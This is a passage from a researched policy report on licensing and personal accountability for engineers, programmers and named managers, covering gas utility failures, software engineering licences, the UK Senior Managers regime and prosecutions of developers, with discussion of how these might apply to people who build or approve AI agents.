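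The NTSB urged Massachusetts to abolish the exemption and require a professional engineer's seal on utility drawings. It believed that a review by every department, along with a seal, would probably have caught the omission, but it is unclear how much the seal would have contributed. Anyone who worked with the sensing lines, licensed or not, might have noticed that they were missing from the plans, while a licensed engineer who had never worked on gas regulators might have missed it, because the licence does not certify knowledge of a particular system.

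The best argument for the seal is that it makes someone responsible for making sure the plans are complete. That engineer has a good reason to ask for the missing maps, whereas the company's engineer could assume that anything outside his department was someone else's concern. But a seal does not guarantee that the engineer will check, since Gillum had the same reason to and did not.

Columbia Gas had once used a cheaper precaution that might have worked better. Until about four years before the accident, it required a technician to watch a pressure gauge during this kind of work and stay in contact with the crew. The company could not explain why it had stopped. Its monitoring centre in Ohio received an alarm within minutes but had no way to close a valve. Three of the NTSB's four recommendations to the company's owner concerned keeping records, assessing the risks of changes, and monitoring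 pressure during work. Like the similar precautions that could have saved Knight Capital, these did not depend on anybody's licence.

Boykin reports in an article for NSPE that Massachusetts ended its exemption for utilities. In September 2019 the NTSB called on every state to require a licensed engineer's approval for gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports that 19 states already required it and 31 did not. That 31 is almost twice NSPE's count of states that exempt utilities, probably because general industrial exemptions cover gas companies in some other states.

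### What researchers have measured

It is impossible to tell from these two disasters how often an engineer's seal prevents one. Even NSPE concedes that nobody can know how many engineering failures licensing has prevented.

Hur and colleagues studied the effect of licensing on engineers' pay and hours, not on safety. They scored each state's requirements for education, experience, examinations and continuing training, and used census survey data on civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012. After adjusting for differences between engineers and between states, they found that pay was 0.7% higher and working hours 0.9% longer in the strictest states. Both differences could have been due to chance.

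One additional test implies that requiring the professional examination cut engineers' pay by about 10%, although a barrier to entry should raise pay if it has any effect. The estimate relies on Ohio and Arkansas, the only states that began to require the examination during the period. Two states are too few to support such a conclusion, because a local downturn in either could produce the same result.

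The exemption helps explain the main finding, since a stricter licence can hardly create a shortage of engineers if most of them can work without it. The data also did not show who held a licence, so the study could have missed a benefit to those who did. Kleiner and Soltas estimated large losses from licensing in other occupations. Engineering seems to have avoided most of these losses because most engineers do not need a licence. For the same reason, any gain in safety probably comes from the minority of projects that need a seal.

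Researchers could test whether requiring an engineer's seal improves safety by comparing Massachusetts gas projects before and after the state's exemption ended with projects in states that kept theirs. Explosions are too rare to be a good measure, but inspectors could count errors in the plans. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the seal from that of the other precautions gas companies adopted after the accident.

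### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering it would license. Wittliff (2012), in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*, reports that Don Bagert received the first licence that year. The board licensed more than 60 others based on their experience. According to NSPE's *Alliance Builds Support for Software Engineering PE Exam* (2009), it closed that route in 2006, and candidates then had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. In 2009 Texas was still the only state that licensed software engineers.

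The board had asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an examination for software engineers. ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing. ACM (2002) explained that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give such an assurance.

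Knight and Leveson had led an ACM task force on software that could endanger people. Some of their objections concerned the existing examinations. The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. The licensing system used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that these could test the skills needed for safety-critical software. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, and parts of it would be out of date by then.

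A state could probably fix these problems by writing a separate examination for programmers and revising it every year. Deciding what to test would be harder, because different kinds of software need different techniques, researchers had properly evaluated few of those techniques, and experts did not agree on what every programmer should know. A demanding examination would exclude too many people from an occupation that was short of workers, while an easy one would do little for safety.

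Knight and Leveson also warned about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, partly because programming was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson expected a licence to change that, and feared that juries and insurers would then decide what counted as good practice, regardless of what engineers thought. Research on defensive medicine gives some support to this fear. But people harmed by bad software might use the prospect of lawsuits to argue for a licence, since it would let them sue engineers for malpractice.

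Their most damaging objection was that the licence would exempt most of the people who write safety-critical software. Companies and government agencies produce nearly all of it, and the industrial exemption or a similar one would cover their employees, so the law would apply to consultants and teachers instead.

David Parnas, a computer scientist and one of the best-known supporters of licensing, accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, agrees that experts will never settle on a list of facts that every programmer must know, because the list is enormous and much of it soon becomes useless. He would instead test whether people can apply a small number of lasting principles. He also argues that progress on licensing is "almost inconsequential" without laws that reserve certain work for licensed people, so he sees the exemption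 as a reason to change the law.

Parnas cites the poor quality of most software, including the design blamed for two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This is good evidence of a problem but much weaker evidence that licences would solve it. An article in Machine Design claims that licensed engineers in charge of the aircraft's design could well have prevented the crashes. But the Hyatt Regency had licensed engineers in charge, and they approved a connection without calculating whether it would hold.

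### An examination with 81 candidates

Supporters of licensing eventually got an examination for software engineers. By 2009 ten state boards had asked for one, as the rules required, and IEEE-USA, an American engineers' association, led the work of writing it. The organisers surveyed practising software engineers about their tasks and the knowledge they needed. In the resulting syllabus, which Thornton lists, 17.5% of the questions covered working out what a system must do, 15% covered safety, security and privacy, and 12.5% covered testing. The examination was much closer to a programmer's work than FINRA's Series 57.

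The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing examinations, first offered the software engineering examination in April 2013. Wittliff, then president of NSPE, expected it to open a route to a licence for thousands of software engineers. The first five annual sittings attracted 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people registered for the next one. NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 new candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its directors decided to end this one after April 2019.

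The IEEE Computer Society had earlier surveyed 3,500 of its members, and three in five of the 781 who replied thought that software engineers should need a licence for work affecting public safety. That is about 470 people, nearly six times as many as took the examination in its first five years. Some of them already had licences in other branches of engineering, and others probably did not do such work. Supporting a requirement in a survey also takes much less effort than studying for two examinations that an employer does not ask for.

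### Canada and the word "engineer"

In Canada, the debate centred on who could use the title. A Newfoundland university's computer science department started a degree in "software engineering", and the university's engineers complained to the regulators, because Canadian law restricts the use of "engineering". The regulators feared that students and the public would think graduates could practise as professional engineers, and asked the university to rename the degree. The disagreement became a national legal dispute. Computer scientists saw it as an attack on academic freedom, although the regulators had not tried to change what the department taught.

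By late 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software. Most had trained in related fields, such as electrical engineering, and few had studied computer science. Someone who relied on the title might therefore have hired an engineer with little formal training in software. There was also no clear rule about which software projects needed a licensed engineer.

NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur report in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) that every Canadian province and territory now reserves the title "software engineer", but that each regulates the work differently. Engineers Canada, the regulators' national body, has found the work difficult to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Restricting the title does little to solve this problem, since an employer can call the same person a developer.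 When Texas introduced its licence, the Rice professors similarly renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

### Why the American licence failed

Software engineering's unsettled body of knowledge made the licence harder to design, but it does not explain why so few people wanted one. The organisers still agreed on a syllabus, and boards in several states were ready to use the examination. The 81 candidates were too few to show whether passing it made anyone a safer programmer.

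Hur and colleagues report that 31% of civil engineers had a licence in 2012, but only 9% of electrical engineers and 9% of industrial engineers. Electrical engineering has an established body of knowledge and its own licensing examination, so having these is not enough to make people seek a licence. Civil engineers design roads and buildings whose plans often need official approval and a seal, whereas many electrical engineers work for manufacturers that need neither. Most programmers also work for employers that don't need official approval or a seal for their designs.

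The Texas licence for software engineers had little effect. Four years after it was introduced, the Rice professors, who had opposed licensing from the start, wrote that it had had "practically no effect", good or bad. No student had asked them about it, and their graduates said it was almost invisible in the state's software companies. This is anecdotal evidence from two opponents, but they had expected the licence to do harm and admitted that it had not.

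The entry requirements discouraged some candidates too. Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, partly blames the low numbers on the general examination that candidates had to pass first, because many competent programmers had no preparation for it. A more relevant first examination might have doubled or tripled the number of candidates, but even triple the number would have been fewer than 50 a year.

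Employers' opposition had a less direct effect. Wittliff reports resistance from companies whose software engineers would have needed licences, and Parnas thinks some employers dislike the idea of staff who must put public safety before profit. But companies did not need to fight the examination while the industrial exemption let them ignore it. The campaign's organisers had decided not to challenge that exemption, which probably made the licence easier to introduce and left most programmers with no reason to get one.

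The best explanation for why so few people took the examination is therefore that no law required it. Resistance from employers and disagreement among computer scientists help explain why legislators never made it compulsory. A voluntary qualification for people who build AI agents would probably also attract few candidates, unless customers or insurers began to insist on it. A compulsory licence with the usual industrial exemption would cover a freelance consultant who builds an agent for a dentist, but almost nobody who works for OpenAI or HubSpot.

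## Named responsible managers in British finance

A British bank must assign its main responsibilities to named senior managers, and a regulator can fine any manager who fails to take reasonable steps to meet them. A regulator approves these managers without a state examination, and their employers vouch for the next layer of staff. A bank cannot avoid personal accountability by keeping engineers or managers on its own payroll, as American manufacturers can under the industrial exemption.

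Two regulators run this arrangement, which is called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime began with banks in March 2016, fully covered insurers by the end of 2018 and reached most other financial firms in December 2019.

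The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the idea of named responsible managers to a parliamentary commission that reported in 2013. The commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

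### What the regime requires

The regime sorts employees by how much harm they could do:

| | Senior managers | Certified staff | Other financial staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chief executive, head of operations, chair of the risk committee | Significant risk-takers, people who approve trading algorithms | Junior analysts |
| Who judges their fitness | The employer, then a regulator | The employer, on appointment and every year | Nobody, under this regime |
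| Conduct rules | The basic rules, plus a duty to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business | Act with integrity, skill and care, and cooperate with regulators | The same basic rules |

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. The firm must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing, to somebody. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers and interviewed about 5% of the candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, perhaps in some cases because they expected a refusal.

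To hold a senior manager liable for a breach in their area, the regulator must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to stop it, according to Mondaq's *Individual accountability*. The government had planned to presume managers responsible for such breaches, but it dropped the presumption before the regime began.

Certification under this regime is stricter than a car mechanic's, because a firm cannot give a certified job to someone it has not certified. But the employer decides who is fit for the job. Some certified jobs, such as giving certain kinds of investment advice, also require a qualification. For the others, the public relies on managers' opinions of people they work with, which may be no more reliable than hospital supervisors' ratings of new doctors.

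A firm hiring a senior manager or certified employee must ask every employer the person has had in the previous six years for a reference covering past conduct. The aim is to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between firms, as many American financial advisers do.

### Who answers for a trading algorithm

The regime has covered people responsible for trading algorithms since 2016. Finextra's *FCA publishes accountability rules for alorithmic and high-frequency traders* reports that banks had until 7 September that year to comply, almost five months before FINRA's rule took effect in the United States.

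The FCA requires a firm to certify anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of several. The firm must also certify anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the law and the trading venue's rules, or who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance, including testing. An algorithm that cannot yet send orders because it is still in development does not count as deployed, so a programmer who only writes the code does not need a certificate. FINRA, by contrast, registers the people who design algorithms.

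The FCA also anticipated that people might sign approvals they have not read. If several people of different rank approve the same aspect of an algorithm, normally only the most senior counts as the approver. But if the firm's procedures do not require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, both count.

The British rule applies equally to algorithms that the firm buys. This is a considerable advantage for regulating AI agents, because the regulator needs to know only who approved the agent for use, not which of several companies designed the faulty part. The disadvantage is that the approver may understand little about how the product works and have to rely on the supplier's assurances.

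### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take it over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, would build and operate the platform with help from outside suppliers.

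TSB moved its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches were disrupted. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it completely.

The PRA could readily identify the person in charge because Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had a statement of responsibilities that covered the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable.

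The PRA fined Abarca for relying on SABIS's assurances without checking them adequately. On 5 April SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished, and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed their own readiness. The fourth did so five days later. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations also mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for updated confirmations before the bank decided on 18 April to go ahead, and he did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it. He had also not made sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS's abilities after services that TSB had already moved to the new platform ran into trouble.

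On 17 April Abarca assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter, so directors who read only those papers could not see how many of the letter's statements were predictions.

The PRA based his fine on his income of about £777,000 in the year before the migration. It set the penalty at 15% of that income, or £116,600, then took off 30% because he agreed to settle, leaving £81,620, about five and a half weeks' pay. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness, and saw no need to raise the fine to deter others. The two regulators jointly fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the PRA, and Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

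Abarca's fine came almost five years after the failure, and he could probably afford it on his salary. The public finding against him may have been the heavier punishment, since anyone considering him for a similar job can read 30 pages about his errors. A fine that took the same share of income would be harder on a less senior engineer, but that engineer would also have had less power to delay the migration.

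The case is useful for people who buy AI agents because it turns "reasonable steps" into specific tasks. A manager who relies on a supplier needs more than a contract that follows the rules. The manager should also find out which tests are complete, check whether the supplier has questioned its own suppliers, and reconsider after early problems.

Abarca did not take those steps, even though he was personally accountable and had held the role since the regime began. But he had played a key part in postponing the migration from its original date of November 2017. This may be a case of a named manager resisting pressure to release a product too early, though he might have done the same without a personal duty.

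### Evidence that behaviour has changed

The PRA's 2020 evaluation is the most detailed study of the regime. Among those who answered its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the governance teams that administer the regime within firms thought it had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, questions this optimism, noting that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. The response rate was good, with about 120 of the 140 firms approached answering, but these firms were telling their own regulator whether its policy worked, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. The PRA acknowledged this difficulty and advised caution. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, that also found improvement, but its 60 respondents were senior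 managers judging the conduct of people like themselves.

Surveys of ordinary employees are better evidence, because employees have less reason to flatter their bosses. In an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, the share of respondents who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the mix of firms and employees surveyed changed over that period, and there is no similar group outside the regime for comparison, so the rise might have happened anyway.

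Firms seem reluctant to report misconduct formally. They must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules with a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 approved roles, and 104 about certified staff. The PRA itself called the number of notifications modest. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. Some of those cuts came before the regime began, and others may not have involved a broken rule, so the figures do not prove under-reporting.

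Enforcement has been rare too. Between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned breaches of older standards. In its *TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023), the campaign group Transparency Task Force blames regulators for not using powers they already have. Hickman (2022) similarly concluded in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that the regime could improve banking culture but was limited by "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application".

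Few enforcement cases could also mean that managers are behaving well. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry, who were divided over whether the lack of enforcement was a failure. Some had seen more professional behaviour and more conscientious decisions. They described the PRA as more consistently engaged than the FCA, which they criticised for understaffing, inexperience and high staff turnover. These criticisms matter because weaker supervision seems to have worsened the conduct of American investment advisers.

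No published study appears to measure whether the regime reduced misconduct or operational failures. Because the regime was introduced in stages, researchers could compare customer complaints or computer failures at banks, which it covered from 2016, with those at investment firms that did not join until December 2019. Insurers would be a poorer comparison because a similar regime already covered their senior managers. Researchers would also have to allow for the other banking reforms of those years.

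### Defensive paperwork

Critics of personal accountability argue that named managers will spend time preparing a defence instead of preventing failures. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees had seen managers bring in lawyers and avoid risk, and described a "cover your back" mentality that could hold up innovation. Some firms also fear having to defend criticism of a former employee in court, so they write vague references that tell the next employer very little. This weakens the regime's main protection against repeat offenders, although 85% of firms told the PRA that the references they received were mostly or always good enough.

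Abarca's one-paragraph assurance shows how such paperwork can fail. He signed it, but it gave the board almost no information about whether the platform worked. It may even have made matters worse, because directors who could have asked to see SABIS's letter had his signed statement that they could rely on it. Requiring him to attach the letter and a list of unfinished tests would have protected the bank better than requiring another signature.

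A related worry is that executives will shift the risk to their employers. FCA rules forbid a firm to pay a fine imposed on an employee, although insurance can cover the cost of a legal defence. A firm could still raise managers' salaries in advance to compensate them for the risk. Hickman and Brener asked about this "danger money", and their interviewees did not support reports that firms were paying it. The regime had put off some candidates, particularly for part-time board positions, but interviewees generally thought it had little effect on recruitment.

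Supporters reply that nobody checks the work unless a named person is responsible for it. The Merrimack Valley explosions illustrate this better than anything in British banking, because the engineer who planned the work assumed that the missing maps were another department's concern. Putting responsibilities in writing can remove that excuse. Firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff and made the board's responsibilities clearer, and about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

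On this evidence, naming a manager is worth doing, mainly because it settles in advance who must ask the questions and whom the regulator can call. It is much less certain that the manager will ask good questions. The drawbacks also seem tolerable. Most firms in the PRA's survey considered the regime proportionate, though smaller firms were less convinced. Nobody seems to have measured what defensive behaviour costs British banks.

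### Lighter rules, and AI

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (July 2025) proposed to reduce the burden on firms without weakening the regime's overall effect on standards. It suggested removing the Certification Regime from legislation and letting the regulators replace it with more flexible rules. That could spare firms some pointless annual reviews, but it would also make it easier to drop roles from the list of those requiring certification just as AI is changing who does the work.

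The parliamentary Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they can use AI, and when they are accountable for harm the AI causes.

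Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, apply to AI. The Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the largest AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties, and the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Designation would give regulators some direct oversight of these suppliers. This would help with a weakness in the regime, since a bank's chief information officer can question an AI company but has no power to inspect it.

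In July 2026 the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* predicted that AI systems would increasingly start transactions and carry out decisions within pre-agreed limits. The review nonetheless found that the regulatory framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says that the Senior Managers Regime will stay the same but expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

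The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

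That reminder does not specify what a careful manager should do. Abarca could have asked whether the remaining tests were finished, but an agent that chooses its own methods can pass every test and then do something nobody tested. Its behaviour may also change when a supplier updates the model. A certified person must approve each amendment to a trading algorithm, but that rule would be hard to apply to an agent if the bank did not know the supplier had changed the model.

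The FCA's certification function for people who approve algorithms covers only trading, so nobody needs a certificate specifically to approve an agent that handles complaints. The head of a significant complaints department would normally need a certificate for that role. The FCA also says its certification function for people who deal with clients probably excludes simple or largely automated roles. As agents take over more of this work, fewer of the remaining staff may need certification.

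### Extending the model to AI developers

In late 2023 Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, proposed in the Law Gazette that Britain should regulate AI developers as a profession. They borrowed from financial regulation the idea that rules should depend on what people do, not on their job titles or degrees. This would avoid the Canadian argument over who may be called an engineer. They define an AI professional as anyone who develops AI systems in the course of business, including paid staff at non-profits.

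Turner and Goodman suggest that professional duties would encourage developers to question their superiors, as junior lawyers can. They accept that these duties would have to work alongside rules for companies and for the technology. However, their definition covers far more people than the British rule for trading algorithms, which leaves out programmers who do not approve or monitor what they build. It would include a junior employee who changes a few lines of an agent's code and has no say over its release.

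A closer copy of the British model would require each company to name the person who approves an agent's release and each substantial change to it. A bank cannot refuse to name its senior managers, because it needs official permission to operate. Most companies that build AI agents need no such permission, so a regulator would first need the power to fine them or stop them from selling their agents.

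## Programmers and operators prosecuted for what machines did

Prosecutors do not need a register to hold an individual responsible for what a machine did. In the United States they have charged several programmers over their software, and one woman whose job was to watch a self-driving car. None of the programmers needed a licence to write the code. The outcomes of their cases depended mostly on what they knew about how it was used.

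### Jitesh Thakkar and the software for fake orders

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois company that wrote custom trading software. In October 2011 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, asked him for a tool to trade futures on the S&P 500 share index. Sarao used it for spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them. A large fake order to sell, for example, suggests that supply is high and pushes the price down. The spoofer then buys cheaply and cancels the order to sell.

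A spoofer risks having somebody accept the fake order. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), Thakkar's software reduced this risk in two ways. First, it moved the fake order to the back of the queue whenever a large enough new order joined. The exchange filled orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, and sent an order to the back if its size increased, so the software changed an order for 300 contracts to 299 and back. Second, if someone still accepted part of Sarao's order, the software immediately cancelled the rest.

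The CFTC alleged that Thakkar understood the purpose of these features. He had written in the contract that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on the orders, meaning he did not want anyone to accept them. Sarao had also asked him to make the changes less frequent because they "started to look a little strange". In March 2012, after delivering the first versions of the software, Thakkar joined a CFTC subcommittee on high-frequency trading, where a working group discussed spoofing.

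In February 2018 a federal indictment charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) describes him as the first non-trader the department had prosecuted for a spoofing offence. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty, testified that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But Sarao also admitted that the two had never agreed to spoof the market, and that he alone decided when to place or cancel an order.

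The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence of an agreement. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other two charges, with ten of the twelve favouring acquittal. The Justice Department then dropped the case, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports.

According to Perkins Coie, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar knew or had reason to know that Sarao was using the tool to spoof, and that Thakkar substantially helped him. Writing the tool was not enough for a conviction. In an earlier case, prosecutors convicted a trader, Michael Coscia, who received a three-year sentence, but did not charge the programmer who wrote his software. They later said this was because the programmer had not known what Coscia intended.

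The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and Edge. In 2020 it agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). Edge agreed to pay $72,600, three times what Sarao had paid for the software, and to stop programming for traders for two years. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) includes a finding that Edge knew about the planned spoofing. Edge neither admitted nor denied that finding.

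The two-year ban resembled a licence suspension, although Edge had never held a licence. But it applied to Edge and people acting for it, so it seems to have left Thakkar free to write trading software for someone else. A regulator with a register of individuals could have suspended him personally, probably on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. An examination would have made less difference, because the dispute was about whether Thakkar knew what Sarao was planning, not whether he knew what spoofing was.

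### Madoff's programmers

The programmers Jerome O'Hara and George Perez joined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm in 1990 and 1991. Madoff claimed to invest his clients' money but bought nothing with it, and he used other clients' money to pay those who withdrew. O'Hara and Perez wrote what the firm called "special programs", which produced false records to satisfy the SEC and a European accounting firm. Some of these generated sizes and times for trades that had never happened, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff's Fraudulent Investment Advisory Business Sentenced* (2014).

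Prosecutors had much more evidence of what the two programmers knew than in Thakkar's case. In 2006 the two urged Madoff to close the advisory business, and he refused. When they were arrested, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Two Former Computer Programmers* (2009) quoted a note from O'Hara's desk: "I won't lie any longer." Prosecutors alleged that one or both men had tried to delete 218 of the 225 special programs. They also alleged that Madoff told his deputy to pay the men whatever they wanted, and that each received a raise of about 25% and a bonus of about $60,000. Both kept programming for the business.

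In March 2014 a jury convicted each of them on eight counts of securities fraud, falsifying records and conspiracy. The judge sentenced them each to two and a half years in prison and ordered each to forfeit more than $19 billion.

On appeal, the programmers described themselves as "mid-level technical workers with narrow roles". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument in *United States v. Bonventre* because the only purpose of the special programs was to deceive people efficiently, and the fraud could not have continued without them. Sarao, by contrast, had decided for himself how to use Thakkar's software. The judges also treated the programmers' complaints, their acceptance of more money, and their deletion of the programs as evidence of guilty knowledge.

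This is one of the few documented cases of programmers telling an employer they would no longer do something wrong. Supporters of licensing hope that the risk of losing a licence would make programmers more likely to stand by such refusals. But O'Hara and Perez already risked prison and still accepted Madoff's money. A duty to tell a regulator might have worked better, since the SEC was reviewing the firm during those years and did not know its records were false.

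FINRA introduced its registration rule for algorithm designers long after the fraud ended. The rule probably would not have covered these programs anyway, because they produced records of imaginary trades and never sent an order to a market.

The case might also discourage programmers from putting concerns in writing. Someone who writes down a concern and then stays in the job has created evidence of knowledge, even if they stayed to fix the problem. O'Hara and Perez did much more than that, but a nervous engineer may not notice the difference.

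### James Liang and the emissions test

James Liang, who had worked for Volkswagen since 1983, helped design a diesel engine for the American market. In about 2006 he and his colleagues realised that it could not satisfy both customers and new emissions standards. They planned software that recognised the standard driving pattern of an official test and reduced emissions only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 40 times more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Liang's job included adjusting the software to recognise the test reliably.

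He later moved to the United States, where his title was Leader of Diesel Competence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Liang admitted attending a meeting in March 2007 at which colleagues told federal officials that the cars complied with the law, and knowing that this was false. He also knew that part of a software update in about 2014, which Volkswagen presented to customers as an improvement, made the cheating more precise. About 500,000 cars contained the software.

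Liang pleaded guilty to a single charge of conspiracy to commit fraud and violate the Clean Air Act, which required proof that he had joined the conspiracy knowingly. He received 40 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. DW reports that the judge also fined him $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had requested, even though he had helped them investigate others. Volkswagen itself agreed to plead guilty to three offences in a separate U.S. Department of Justice *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

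The threat of prison had not stopped the conspiracy, which lasted nearly ten years. It began to fail when independent researchers measured emissions on the road. Striking Liang off a register afterwards would have added little to his punishment, and he knew without taking an examination that cheating a government test was wrong. Having an official repeat the road test every year would probably have prevented more pollution than either measure.

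### Roman Storm's unfinished case

Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to make it harder to trace. Some users want privacy for lawful reasons, and others are hiding stolen funds. The service relied on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain. Storm's case is closer than the others to that of someone who builds an AI agent, because the software moved strangers' money without needing him to approve each transfer.

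Prosecutors accused Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the last charge but could not agree on the other two, according to the law firm Foley. His lawyers argue that his work was lawful because the service never took custody of users' money, while prosecutors say he profited from money laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

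Storm's conviction also depended on knowledge, although the name of the offence suggests that his crime was failing to get a licence. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register. They relied instead on a part of the law that covers transmitting money that the defendant knows to come from crime.

In August 2026 the judge moved Storm's retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027, with his motion for acquittal still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm also faces up to five years in prison on the charge he was convicted of, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

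The group exaggerated when it warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code someone else later misused, because prosecutors would still have to prove what the developer knew. But a developer can learn about misuse after releasing software that nobody can withdraw, and it is unclear what the law should expect of the developer then. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction smart contracts that nobody can change, and the government lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash the following March. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

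### Why careless builders usually escape

Serious crimes such as fraud generally require proof that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing or intended it. The Insider's *Eyes Wide Shut* (2014) explains that, under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a defendant who deliberately ignores clear evidence is as guilty as one who knows. The Second Circuit applied the doctrine to Daniel Bonventre, another of Madoff's employees. He had closed his own account with the firm in 2006 after waking "with a sick feeling in his stomach", and said that he had always questioned its steady returns.

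The doctrine still requires the defendant to have suspected something. The law varies between offences and between states, but the general pattern for people who build software is roughly this:

| What the builder knew | Example | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the wrongdoing and helped | Madoff's programmers | Yes |
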